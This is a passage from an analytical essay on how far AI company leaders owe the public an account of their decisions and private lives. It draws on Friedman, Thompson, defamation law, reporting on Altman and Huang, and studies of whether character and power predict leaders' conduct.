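Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of the opposing view in a 1970 *New York Times Magazine* essay. He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the company as they wish, which usually means making as much profit as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends the company's money on a social goal is in effect taxing the shareholders, customers or workers and deciding alone how to use the proceeds. He thought that taxing and spending are tasks for government, and that in a democracy the people who do them should be elected.

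One strength of Friedman's position is that owners, customers and courts can each impose effective penalties, while "the public" often means whichever group is loudest. Another is that a single goal makes an executive easier to judge. A leader who must serve shareholders, users, workers and humanity can excuse failing one group by citing a duty to another. Bovens recognised a version of this problem, the "problem of many eyes", in which several forums judge the same conduct by conflicting standards.

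The argument is also a problem for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their leaders say they act for humanity's benefit, and Friedman thought executives who took on public tasks should be chosen as public officials are. He allowed owners to set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital. Investors in these two companies knew about the mission when they bought their shares, so the complaint about taxing shareholders doesn't apply. But the investors' consent gives the leaders no authority to decide what is good for people who never invested.

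Friedman relied on two conditions that frontier AI meets poorly. He assumed that owners could discipline an executive, but at Meta, SpaceX and, on general matters, Anthropic, outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. He also assumed that the government had written adequate rules for business, but the US government has so far left most decisions about frontier models to the developers.

Customers and courts are also limited checks on developers. Customers punish a bad product, but a model may work well for someone who uses it to commit fraud. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and only when a victim can show who caused it and which legal duty they broke. They also cannot collect more than a company has. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it enough.

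The most persuasive objection to public accountability is about who would judge the leaders. In September 2026, after AI leaders called for slower development, President Trump threatened their companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of the industry without announcing it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House accord on AI, disclosed the investigation the next morning, and within days joined the administration's new task force on dealings with the same companies. Austin suspects that the threat of antitrust enforcement is meant to discourage the companies from slowing down. That motive is unproven, but a chief executive would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

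In this case a politician threatened leaders for being too cautious. Political control and public accountability can therefore conflict, and a company that answered to the president alone might behave worse than one that answered to its founders. Too much supervision can also make organisations obsessed with rules and unable to learn, as Bovens warned.

The public forum that holds a leader accountable can be a court or an auditor as well as a politician. Bovens distinguished several purposes of accountability, among them giving voters control and preventing the abuse of power. Independent courts and auditors often prevent abuse better than elected officials do, and they can also restrain those officials. A judge who hears evidence under a published standard is much less likely than a president to punish a company for its opinions.

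The objections therefore make a better case for a narrow duty than for no duty. AI leaders owe an account of decisions that expose people to serious danger without their consent, and they owe it to a body that neither they nor the president can dismiss at will. They need not justify their prices or research preferences to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint safety body modelled on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Austin pointed out that the brokers' regulator works because a government agency oversees it, and the new body has no such overseer.

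### How far the public trusts AI leaders

Polls show whether the public is content to leave decisions to these leaders, and who it might prefer to make them. They cannot establish that the leaders have a duty to be accountable, since people may misjudge a leader's honesty.

The Pew Research Center asked 1,754 American adults between 16 and 23 November 2026 how much confidence they had in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33% had confidence. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) divided that figure into 4% with a great deal and 29% with a fair amount. Another 45% had little and 22% had none. The margin of error was 2.6 percentage points. The question covered the whole technology industry, so answers may reflect feelings about social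 media or online shopping as much as AI.

A poll for CNBC in August 2026 asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives: "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 71% did not trust Zuckerberg, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported that 26% trusted Pichai and 24% trusted Amodei.

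The figures for trust and distrust do not show that young Americans think worse of Amodei than of Altman. They add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they did not know. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust". Opinions of the famous leaders are more informative, and they were already poor before this year. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported that in February 2025, 54% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Musk and about two-thirds had one of Zuckerberg. That question was about the men in general and did not mention AI.

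Trust in companies' use of AI is also low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The question was about businesses of every kind, most of which buy AI rather than develop it.

Most Americans want someone other than AI developers to set limits on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Austin cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

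People have no more faith in the politicians who would have to act than in technology leaders. In the Pew survey, 32% had confidence in elected officials, statistically no different from the figure for technology leaders. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which people were about twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as to trust a chief executive or a government leader.

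## Which parts of a leader's life the public may examine

Leaders who must explain dangerous decisions to the public do not, for that reason alone, have to explain their marriages or illnesses. But private facts can affect those decisions. For example, a leader with a secret stake in a chip maker has a financial reason to buy its chips even when others are better. Philosophers and judges have worked on this problem mainly for politicians, so their answers need some adjustment to apply to people who run companies.

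### Thompson's test and Nagel's defence of concealment

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson addressed this question in *The Private Lives of Public Officials* (1981) and returned to it for decades. He starts from the view that privacy has value for everyone, including officials. He argues that private facts about officials may be disclosed only to the extent that they bear on the office, and that public curiosity alone does not justify publishing them.

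*Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) sets out the standards Thompson uses. Higher offices justify more scrutiny. A fact is relevant if it has a causal or symbolic connection to what the job requires. Griffin Bell, for example, belonged to a club that discriminated, although as attorney general he was responsible for enforcing civil rights law. Career officials are also open to scrutiny, but generally from their superiors rather than the public. Officials who make their personal lives part of their public image can't complain when others check whether that image is accurate.

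None of this was meant to justify prying. Thompson (2004) wrote in *Private Life and Public Office*, "The preoccupation with private vice has become a public vice." He argued that personal ethics grows out of face-to-face relations, whereas political ethics sets standards for institutions in which people must judge strangers at a distance. For example, an official who is faithful to his wife can still mislead a legislature. But by the same reasoning, officials can be held to stricter standards than other people. Thompson (2018) noted in *Political Ethics* that they may have to disclose information that an ordinary citizen could keep private.

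Thompson's reasons are democratic. Officials act on behalf of citizens, who need certain facts to hold them to account. AI leaders have no such role, so the case for examining them must rest on the danger they can cause. That supports the causal part of his test better than the symbolic part. An attorney general who belongs to a discriminatory club casts doubt on equal justice, but a chief executive holds no comparable public office to discredit. The standard about public image applies fully to AI leaders, because a founder who raises money and recruits scientists by promising to be more trustworthy than rivals has invited the public to check that promise.

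In *Up Close and Personal*, Mendus (2010) argued that the more unchecked power and discretion a post carries, the more the public may ask about the moral character of whoever holds it. She pointed to US Supreme Court justices, who serve for life and decide questions that rules don't settle. By that reasoning, the public may examine Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whom nobody can outvote, more than Sundar Pichai, whom a board can dismiss.

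Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, thinks the public already sees far too much. *What Virtue Privacy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes at length from Nagel's 1998 essay on concealment. Nagel observed that everyone feels envy, contempt, lust and boredom, and that people get along because they agree not to mention most of it. In one example, a writer at a party meets a critic who has just panned his book, and they talk about property prices. If either mentioned the review, both would have to respond, and they would only quarrel. Nagel also thought that reticence protects the inner life, which would wither or become distorted under constant observation.

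Nagel applied this to Clarence Thomas, whom President George H. W. Bush nominated to the Supreme Court in 1991. Anita Hill, a law professor who had worked for Thomas, accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. Nagel believed her, but thought the conduct was mere personal crudeness and irrelevant to the post. This is the weakest part of his case, because some of the alleged harassment took place while Thomas chaired the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination. Such conduct would bear directly on his fitness to interpret that law. Mendus added that privacy has often protected men at women's expense. British law stopped men from beating their cattle about 170 years before it fully restrained them from beating their wives.

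Hanson is suspicious of privacy for a different reason. He thinks people may use it mainly for hypocrisy, endorsing strict rules while quietly escaping them. He grants that it can also protect people from rules that are too strict. Nagel's defence is strongest for half-formed thoughts and intimacy between equals, and much weaker for a leader's finances or treatment of subordinates.

### How the law draws the line

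Under American law, how freely the public may examine a person's life depends mostly on who that person is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 jury award to a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, who had sued the newspaper over a civil rights advertisement that contained several small errors. The court held that a public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher did not just make a careless mistake but knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Three years later the court extended the rule to public figures outside government.

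*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) defined public figures. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist. The court ruled that Gertz was a private person, who could recover for the harm he suffered by proving a lesser fault such as negligence. It described two kinds of public figure. Some people are so famous or influential that they are public figures for all purposes, while others step into one controversy and become public figures only for that controversy. Both kinds can usually get the press to carry their reply, and most chose a public role knowing the risk.

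Founders, trustees and senior researchers come out differently under these rules.

| Post | Likely standing in American defamation law | Private facts most likely to bear on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with deciding votes | Public figure for all purposes if as famous as Musk or Altman, otherwise at least in disputes about the company | Outside investments, an illness that impairs judgement |
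| Trustee | Public figure in disputes about the trust, or for all purposes if already famous | Money from the company or its investors, close ties to its executives |
| Senior researcher | Usually a private person | Outside pay, faked or suppressed test results |

People in the same post can be public figures to very different degrees, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust show. Ben Bernanke was a public figure long before he joined because he had run the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, could argue that he is a public figure only in matters of the trust's work. Few private facts about either man are relevant, but those few are important because the trust is supposed to be independent of the company it oversees.

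A researcher does not become a public figure just because a newspaper writes about the research. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to treat a scientist as a public figure because of the attention he received after a senator mocked his federally funded work on aggression in monkeys. A researcher who publishes an open letter accusing an AI company of recklessness has entered a controversy and would probably count as a public figure within it. For other researchers, Thompson's standard for career officials fits well. They should disclose outside pay to their employer, and the public needs to know about it only if the employer ignores a serious conflict of interest.

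Defamation law covers false statements, while a separate rule lets people sue over highly offensive disclosures of true private facts. That rule exempts newsworthy matters, and almost anything about a famous person can seem newsworthy. Allen (1999), in *Privacy and the Public Official*, judged that American privacy laws are of little practical value to public figures. But the laws occasionally work. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $140 million from Gawker, a website that had published part of a sex tape. The technology investor Peter Thiel, whose private life Gawker had once written about, had secretly paid for the lawsuit, and Gawker went bankrupt. Rich leaders are therefore better able to protect their privacy than the case law suggests.

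European judges look harder at the fact itself. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both private life and free expression, and the court in Strasbourg weighs one against the other. In two judgments of February 2012, *Axel Springer v. Germany* and *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, it listed what to consider:

- whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
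- how the person has behaved towards the media in the past
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe a penalty the publisher received

In *Axel Springer*, a newspaper had reported that police arrested a television actor with cocaine at a Munich beer festival. The court ruled for the newspaper because the actor was well known and had sought publicity, and because the report was true and concerned a criminal offence. In *Von Hannover*, Princess Caroline of Monaco objected to a photograph of her on a skiing holiday. The court allowed it because the accompanying article discussed how her family was coping with the illness of her father, the reigning prince. In 2004 the same court had ruled in her favour over pictures of her shopping and riding, because they contributed nothing to any public debate.

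The European approach is closer to Thompson's, since even a very famous founder can win a privacy case if the story has nothing to do with the founder's power. In the United States, editors largely decide what to publish. Ethics and Journalism's *When Are Public Figures Entitled to Privacy?* describes a convention under which chief executives, like politicians, can expect coverage of a health crisis or an accusation of misconduct if it might affect their work or "generate interest". This convention is much broader than Thompson's test, which includes only the first condition, because the second would justify nearly any coverage.

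### Five facts about an imaginary chief executive

Suppose the head of a frontier developer owns 5% of a start-up that makes AI chips, and her company is about to choose a chip supplier. If the start-up is worth $2 billion and the contract would raise its value by half, she would gain $50 million from a decision she is supposed to make for others. Her fellow directors need to know the size of her stake so that somebody else can choose the supplier. The public needs to know that the conflict exists and who made the decision in her place. Her savings account and index funds can stay private, because no contract she signs would change their value much.

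Suppose the head of an AI company tells one director that a new model has passed its safety review and another that it doesn't need one. She said both things as part of her job, so she has little claim to privacy about them. A board can't supervise an executive who gives its members conflicting accounts. She may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of rules between the two conversations, and the board should compare dates and documents and hear her before deciding that she lied. Because the subject was safety, the public has a strong claim to know what the board concludes. Its claim to see the minutes is weaker, since executives who expect every remark to leak may stop voicing doubts in meetings.

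It is harder to decide whether the public may examine a leader's private beliefs. She might think that AI should one day succeed humanity, and that human extinction would be no tragedy if something better came after. A person's religion or philosophy is usually nobody else's concern, but this belief is about the outcome that safety precautions are meant to prevent, and a leader who would accept that outcome has less reason to take those precautions. If she has stated the belief in a lecture or to her staff, it is fair for reporters to repeat it. But a rule that leaders must declare their beliefs would mostly teach those with alarming views to profess harmless ones. It would be more useful to ask what she would do if a training run endangered people, and who could stop the run if she refused to.

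A theft that a leader committed at sixteen is almost irrelevant. The case for publishing it depends on whether past conduct predicts later conduct, which the next section examines. Even if it does, her thirty years of adult behaviour are better evidence. If she lied about the theft on last year's application for a security clearance, that lie would be relevant because it is recent and concerns her work.

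A similar distinction applies to John Browne's resignation from BP. Respekt's *A Private Affair* recounts that he left after admitting he had lied in court about how he met a male companion, and argues that irrelevant private acts should not count against corporate leaders. Browne's lie was relevant to the oil business in a way his relationship was not, because courts and regulators have to rely on what the head of an oil company tells them. However, he might never have lied if a newspaper had left the relationship alone.

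Finally, suppose she is in a relationship with someone tied to a foreign government. The details of the relationship are private, and the partner, who holds no power, has a separate claim to be left alone. The relationship bears on her office only if a foreign state could use it to obtain model weights or put pressure on her. That risk is serious if the partner is an intelligence officer, but not if the partner merely has a cousin in the postal service, and foreign nationality alone is not evidence of it. The board and government security officials need the full facts. The public needs less detail if it has good reason to trust them, such as a statement that confirms an independent investigation took place and describes any restrictions that followed.

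### The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They told the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had worked on it for more than a year. They interviewed over a hundred people with close connections to Altman, spoke with Altman himself more than a dozen times, and drew on the memos that preceded his dismissal in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the OpenAI staff who had compiled such records.

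The reporters described a pattern in which Altman told different people conflicting things, each of which the listener wanted to hear. They found no single act that explained the distrust. Farrow said that most of their sources felt unable to rely on what Altman told them. In a trivial example, colleagues recalled him claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then proving to be one of the worst in the office. More serious examples include allegations that he concealed some of his financial interests and misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. In one account, he accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of working against him and named another executive as his source. When that executive denied it, Altman denied having said so.

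The article also describes a plan, which OpenAI discussed but never carried out, to have world powers bid against one another for its technology. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it considered for a time. Executives need room to think of bad ideas and drop them. But according to Farrow, some employees threatened to resign over this one, which suggests they thought the company was seriously considering it.

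Altman said the table tennis claim was probably a joke. On the larger criticism, he told the reporters that he had been a people pleaser who avoided conflict, that this had caused some problems, and that he had changed over time. He defended his shift away from early warnings about AI as adapting to changing circumstances. Farrow found some of this persuasive. He thought Altman was not a villain and often believed what he was saying at the time.

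A hundred sources count for less if they are not independent. Farrow remarked that people talk about almost nothing but Altman's honesty after meeting him, so some sources may have based their view of him on what others said. Sutskever and Amodei now compete with Altman. The documents are better evidence because they predate the article and, in some cases, the rivalry. Remnick told listeners that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, licenses content to OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest of its own.

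Most of what the article alleges passes Thompson's test easily because it concerns what Altman, as chief executive, told his board, staff and business partners, many of whom he had recruited by presenting himself as the person to trust with a dangerous technology. The reporters also asked about his sexuality, his upbringing and an assault he suffered as a teenager. Altman did not want to discuss the assault in detail, partly because he thought people would accuse him of seeking sympathy. Those questions have little to do with his office, and his reluctance was reasonable.

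Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating lurid allegations about Altman's private life, which people in the industry repeated as common knowledge, and found no evidence for them. Farrow said that Altman's opponents were pushing the stories, and that some of the material came from intermediaries of Elon Musk, a few of them paid by him. Musk declined an interview, though intermediaries responded to parts of the account during fact-checking. Farrow thought the false claims had made the substantiated criticism harder to see.

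*Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) ends its discussion of the article with the question of whether any of the legal issues the article raised could stop OpenAI or change its course. Altman was still chief executive eight months later.

### The Jensen Huang case

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers depend on, and American law restricts their sale to China. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that the directors cited input from the US government and that they said his return posed no risk to national security.

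Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he apologised at a Senate hearing on 3 December for falling short of Nvidia's standards. He also testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Lawmakers indicated they would keep investigating.

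The public could properly examine the suspected tie, because a foreign intelligence service with influence over Huang might learn about Nvidia's technology or its dealings with Washington. The rest of the relationship was private, except for any breach of company rules, which are for the board to enforce. Suspicion is also not proof. A person can have ties to a government without working for it, and Huang could have been unaware of any such ties.

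The directors were right to seek information from officials, who can know things about foreign agents that no company could find out. Outsiders can seldom check officials' assessments, so the value of an assessment depends on who made it. President Trump's claim of credit for Huang's return makes the assessment Nvidia received less reassuring. If the president wanted a particular result, the public has reason to ask whether the officials who advised Nvidia were free to reach a different one.

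### What scrutiny costs

Rivals benefit from damaging stories, and the rumours about Altman show that some will spread them without evidence. Hanson's essay describes a general pattern of people informing on competitors anonymously. Less reporting would not have stopped the rumours, which were already circulating among investors and officials when Farrow and Marantz checked them. Altman's best public answer is that two experienced reporters looked for months and found nothing. A source with something to gain may still be telling the truth, and editors can handle either case by demanding documents and telling readers about the source's interest.

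A scandal can use up most of the public's attention. Mendus thought this had happened at the hearings for Thomas, who called them a circus, and again in Britain before the 2010 election, when newspapers covered politicians' expense claims for duck houses and moats and neglected the war in Afghanistan. The same could happen with AI. Huang's testimony about smuggled chips matters more to export policy than his apology does, but the apology makes an easier headline. Thompson's test helps because it makes reporters show how a fact bears on the leader's office, which keeps their coverage focused there.

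Scrutiny may also drive away the people best suited to power. Mendus feared that decent candidates would refuse to submit to it, leaving "the second rate and the shameless". *The Political Privacy Dilemma* (Devine, 2023) extends this into a public-interest case for politicians' privacy. Few people reach middle age without embarrassing mistakes, and those who make none may have learned little. Ambitious young people who expect exposure will avoid experiments in living and thinking that would improve their judgement. Once in office, leaders need friends who keep them grounded, and they need to be able to admit errors privately. Scrutiny also burdens women more, because people still judge them more harshly than men over sex and the care of children.

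Devine argues from incentives and does not try to measure how many good candidates stay away. The effect probably varies among AI leaders with the reward. A founder who stands to gain billions and control of a company will put up with a great deal of intrusion, but a trustee with no financial stake has much less reason to. Careless intrusion could therefore deprive oversight bodies of their best members while barely troubling the people they oversee.

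Leaders who suffer from exposure can seldom say so publicly. Allen recalled a congressman who told an audience that he had a duty to open his family life to scrutiny, but later admitted in private that he deeply resented it. His staff had warned him about the consequences of candour. Voters are not very sympathetic. In a 2006 British survey that Devine cites, only 26% of respondents thought that members of parliament and ministers should have a right to keep their private lives private.

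Press scrutiny may also put a leader in physical danger. Attackers targeted Altman's home in April 2026, the same month the *New Yorker* article appeared. The timing does not show that the article led to the attacks, and many people had other reasons to be angry about AI. But a leader whom the press portrays as a threat to humanity may attract someone who believes violence would save lives. Reporters can reduce the risk without weakening accountability by leaving out home addresses, daily routines and children's schools, since these details would not help anyone judge what Altman told his board.

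## Whether character predicts conduct and changes what organisations do

People who examine a leader's past usually assume that it is a guide to what the leader will do next, and that the organisation would act differently under somebody else. Either assumption could be true without the other. A chief executive might be reliably dishonest in a company whose rules limit the effect of that dishonesty, or might have enormous influence and use it in ways nobody could have predicted. Character here means lasting dispositions such as honesty or recklessness, as distinct from single acts, skill or reputation.

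### Cheating schoolchildren and hurried seminarians

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In some tests the children marked their own papers, unaware that the researchers had a copy of their answers, and in others they could pocket coins. Children who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another. The average correlation between two kinds of test was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If honesty scores follow a bell curve, a child who was more honest than average on one test had a 57% chance of being more honest than average on another, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

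In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop. Of those about to speak on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect.

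Philosophers drew large conclusions from such results. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that character traits as people ordinarily understand them may not exist, and that people blame personality for what circumstances caused. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris accepted that people have stable dispositions but thought most were narrow, so that someone might be honest about money and dishonest in exams. This view is known as situationism. If Doris is right, the allegation that Sam Altman told colleagues conflicting things is some evidence of how he treats colleagues, but much weaker evidence of how he would respond to an alarming test result.

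Circumstances do not predict conduct that strongly either. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations. The effect of hurry on the seminarians was about 0.39, and the other effects were similar. Personality measures often correlate with a single act at 0.3 or more. Hurry looks overwhelming in the percentages partly because nobody reported the effect of personality as percentages too.

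### What a long record can predict

Psychologists who measured behaviour many times offer a better answer to situationism. Seymour Epstein had students record their feelings and actions every day for about a month. One day's records predicted another's poorly, but when he averaged each person's records over about two weeks, many of the correlations between averages rose above 0.8. William Fleeson later asked people several times a day how they were acting. The same person was outgoing at some hours and withdrawn at others, but each person's average changed little from week to week.

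Averages are more predictable because accidents of mood and circumstance partly cancel out. If single acts have an average correlation of *r*, the correlation between the averages of two sets of *k* acts is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The table applies this formula to Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23. It shows how often an observer could correctly guess whether someone will be more or less honest than average, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

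| Past acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many later acts | Correct guesses about that later average | Correct guesses about one later act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 70% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 77% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 89% | 65% |

The last column hardly rises, and it would never pass 66% however long the record. A long record shows fairly well what a person is generally like, which is mostly what an employer or business partner needs to know. But people who fear AI often have one decision in mind, such as whether to release a dangerous model, and character predicts any single decision poorly. The true figures for a chief executive could be higher. The children Hartshorne and May studied were much more consistent when the same kind of test was repeated, so ten past decisions about safety reviews should predict the next one better than ten assorted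 facts about a leader's life.

By this reasoning, a pattern that many colleagues describe over many years, like the one *The New Yorker* reported about Altman, is much stronger evidence than a single theft at sixteen, if the episodes are a fair sample. Suppose a leader is honest in 950 of a thousand important conversations. A critic could still fill a damning article with the other fifty, while a loyal biographer could fill a book without mentioning them. A reporter could avoid this problem by checking every instance of one kind of act, such as public promises about safety, instead of only those that critics remember.

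### Executives' private conduct

Researchers have also tested whether executives' behaviour outside work is related to misconduct at work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, compared about a hundred companies that had committed accounting fraud with similar companies that had not. They searched for the top executives' legal infractions, from traffic offences to domestic violence, and for expensive houses, cars and boats.

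In one study, chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Those with a taste for luxury were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but under free-spending chief executives, fraud by other insiders and honest accounting errors were both more likely. The researchers attributed this to looser internal controls. A leader's habits may therefore have their main effect on what subordinates think they can get away with.

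Such a link is of limited use for judging one person, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of executives without a record commit fraud, and a record makes it four times as likely. Then 96% of executives with a record would still commit no fraud. Regulators also miss some frauds, so a few of the comparison companies may have had fraud that was never detected. Finally, a record of speeding tickets was not intended as a predictor of whether someone will ignore a safety team's warning.

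Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018), in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions*, collected more than 300 cases of scandals that had already become public between 1978 and 2012, most of them about sex, according to the radio station WVXU, which broadcast an interview about the research. Others involved dishonesty. Walkling (2017), in *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions*, gave the example of Yahoo's chief executive, Scott Thompson, who allegedly lied about having a computer science degree. Yahoo at first called the false entry in his biography an inadvertent error.

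After such revelations, companies lost market value, profit margins and business partners. They were also more likely to face unrelated shareholder lawsuits and federal investigations, and to have manipulated their earnings. In *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions* (2018), the same researchers reported that executives who kept their jobs earned about $400,000 less afterwards. Most executives kept their jobs, which suggests that their boards thought their value to the company outweighed the damage they had done.

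An executive who cheats on a spouse will not necessarily cheat on the accounts. Cline and colleagues also found that indiscretions were more common at badly governed companies, where boards were less likely to dismiss anyone for them, so a weak board could explain both the affair and the false accounts. A scandal can also prompt lawyers and regulators to look harder at a company and find problems that they would have missed elsewhere. Some of the lost value comes from other people's reactions to the news, which would follow even if the executive's work never changed. These findings give a board reason to investigate, but they don't justify publishing facts that, according to the previous section, should stay private.

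### How power changes people

A person's record also becomes less reliable if they have since become much more powerful. This is hard to study in real companies because corrupt people may seek power in the first place, so Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) assigned power at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders and decided how to divide real money. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could take 50 more, but this cost the follower 60, so the pair ended up poorer. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option that let them take 150 more at a cost of 180 to the followers. The predicted chance of a selfish choice was 39% with one follower and no extra option, 61% with three followers, 59% with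 the extra option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment had 168 leaders and fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers told everyone this result, then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders more followers after five rounds and a more profitable selfish option after ten. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in advance, 47% of those without extra power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with extra power.

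Students who had scored higher for honesty on a personality test weeks earlier made fewer selfish choices in the opening rounds. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty kept them from becoming more selfish once they gained power. Selfish choices increased most among powerful leaders with high testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone without altering it, so they could not establish that it caused the increase, and the finding does not justify choosing chief executives by their testosterone levels.

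"Power" in these experiments combined a more tempting fourth option with having three followers, which made the same loss lighter for each. Power may have changed the students, or they may always have been willing to take money on those terms. AI leaders face similar terms, since the gains from a hasty release go to the company while the risks are spread thinly across a very large number of people. But the students were anonymous and had only an afternoon's earnings at stake, whereas AI leaders act under their own names and can lose their reputations. The experiments can't predict what any one leader would do, though they are a reason to give more weight to a leader's conduct since gaining power than to praise from people who knew the leader as a student.

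### What happened when national leaders died

Researchers can't measure a leader's effect simply by comparing an organisation's results before and after the leader arrives. Voters and boards tend to remove leaders when things are going badly, and some recovery would often follow anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office, because the timing of a death from something like a heart attack doesn't depend on the state of the economy.

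Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because economic trouble can provoke an assassination. After they dropped cases with too little data, 57 deaths from illness or accident remained. They compared each country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

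In some countries, growth changed sharply after a leader died. Mozambique's income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. But growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death, so the average change was close to zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction.

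Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year. If leaders had no effect, the change between two five-year averages would have a variance (the square of the typical variation) of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. Replacing one leader with another unrelated one contributes twice the variance of leaders' effects, so those effects have a variance of about 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation above average, better than about 84% of leaders, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, this would make a country about 16% richer than under an average leader. As a check, the researchers pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier and found no unusual changes.

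The effect on growth came from autocracies, where one standard deviation corresponded to 2.1 percentage points a year. In their main tests, the researchers detected no effect in democracies, though they found a weak one under a few alternative classifications of democracy. The effect was strongest under autocrats whom no political party or legislature could oppose.

An AI company whose founder can elect the whole board has more in common with those autocracies than with a democracy. If the pattern carries over, Mark Zuckerberg's or Elon Musk's character should affect their companies more than Sundar Pichai's affects Google. But none of the 57 cases was a company. Companies face pressure from customers and rivals that countries don't, and a leader who is good for growth may be bad for safety. Jones and Olken found no change in the number of wars after leaders died, but warned that wars are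 too rare for their method to reliably detect a change. Anyone trying to measure a leader's effect on AI disasters would have the same problem and far fewer cases to study.

Even if leaders matter in general, it can be almost impossible to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each of 650 national leaders who had served at least three years contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of them. Assuming that no leader had any effect was more accurate than judging leaders by growth during their time in office. The best estimate of a leader's contribution was about a sixth of the raw figure, so if a country grew 3 percentage points faster than expected under a president, perhaps half a point was due to the president.

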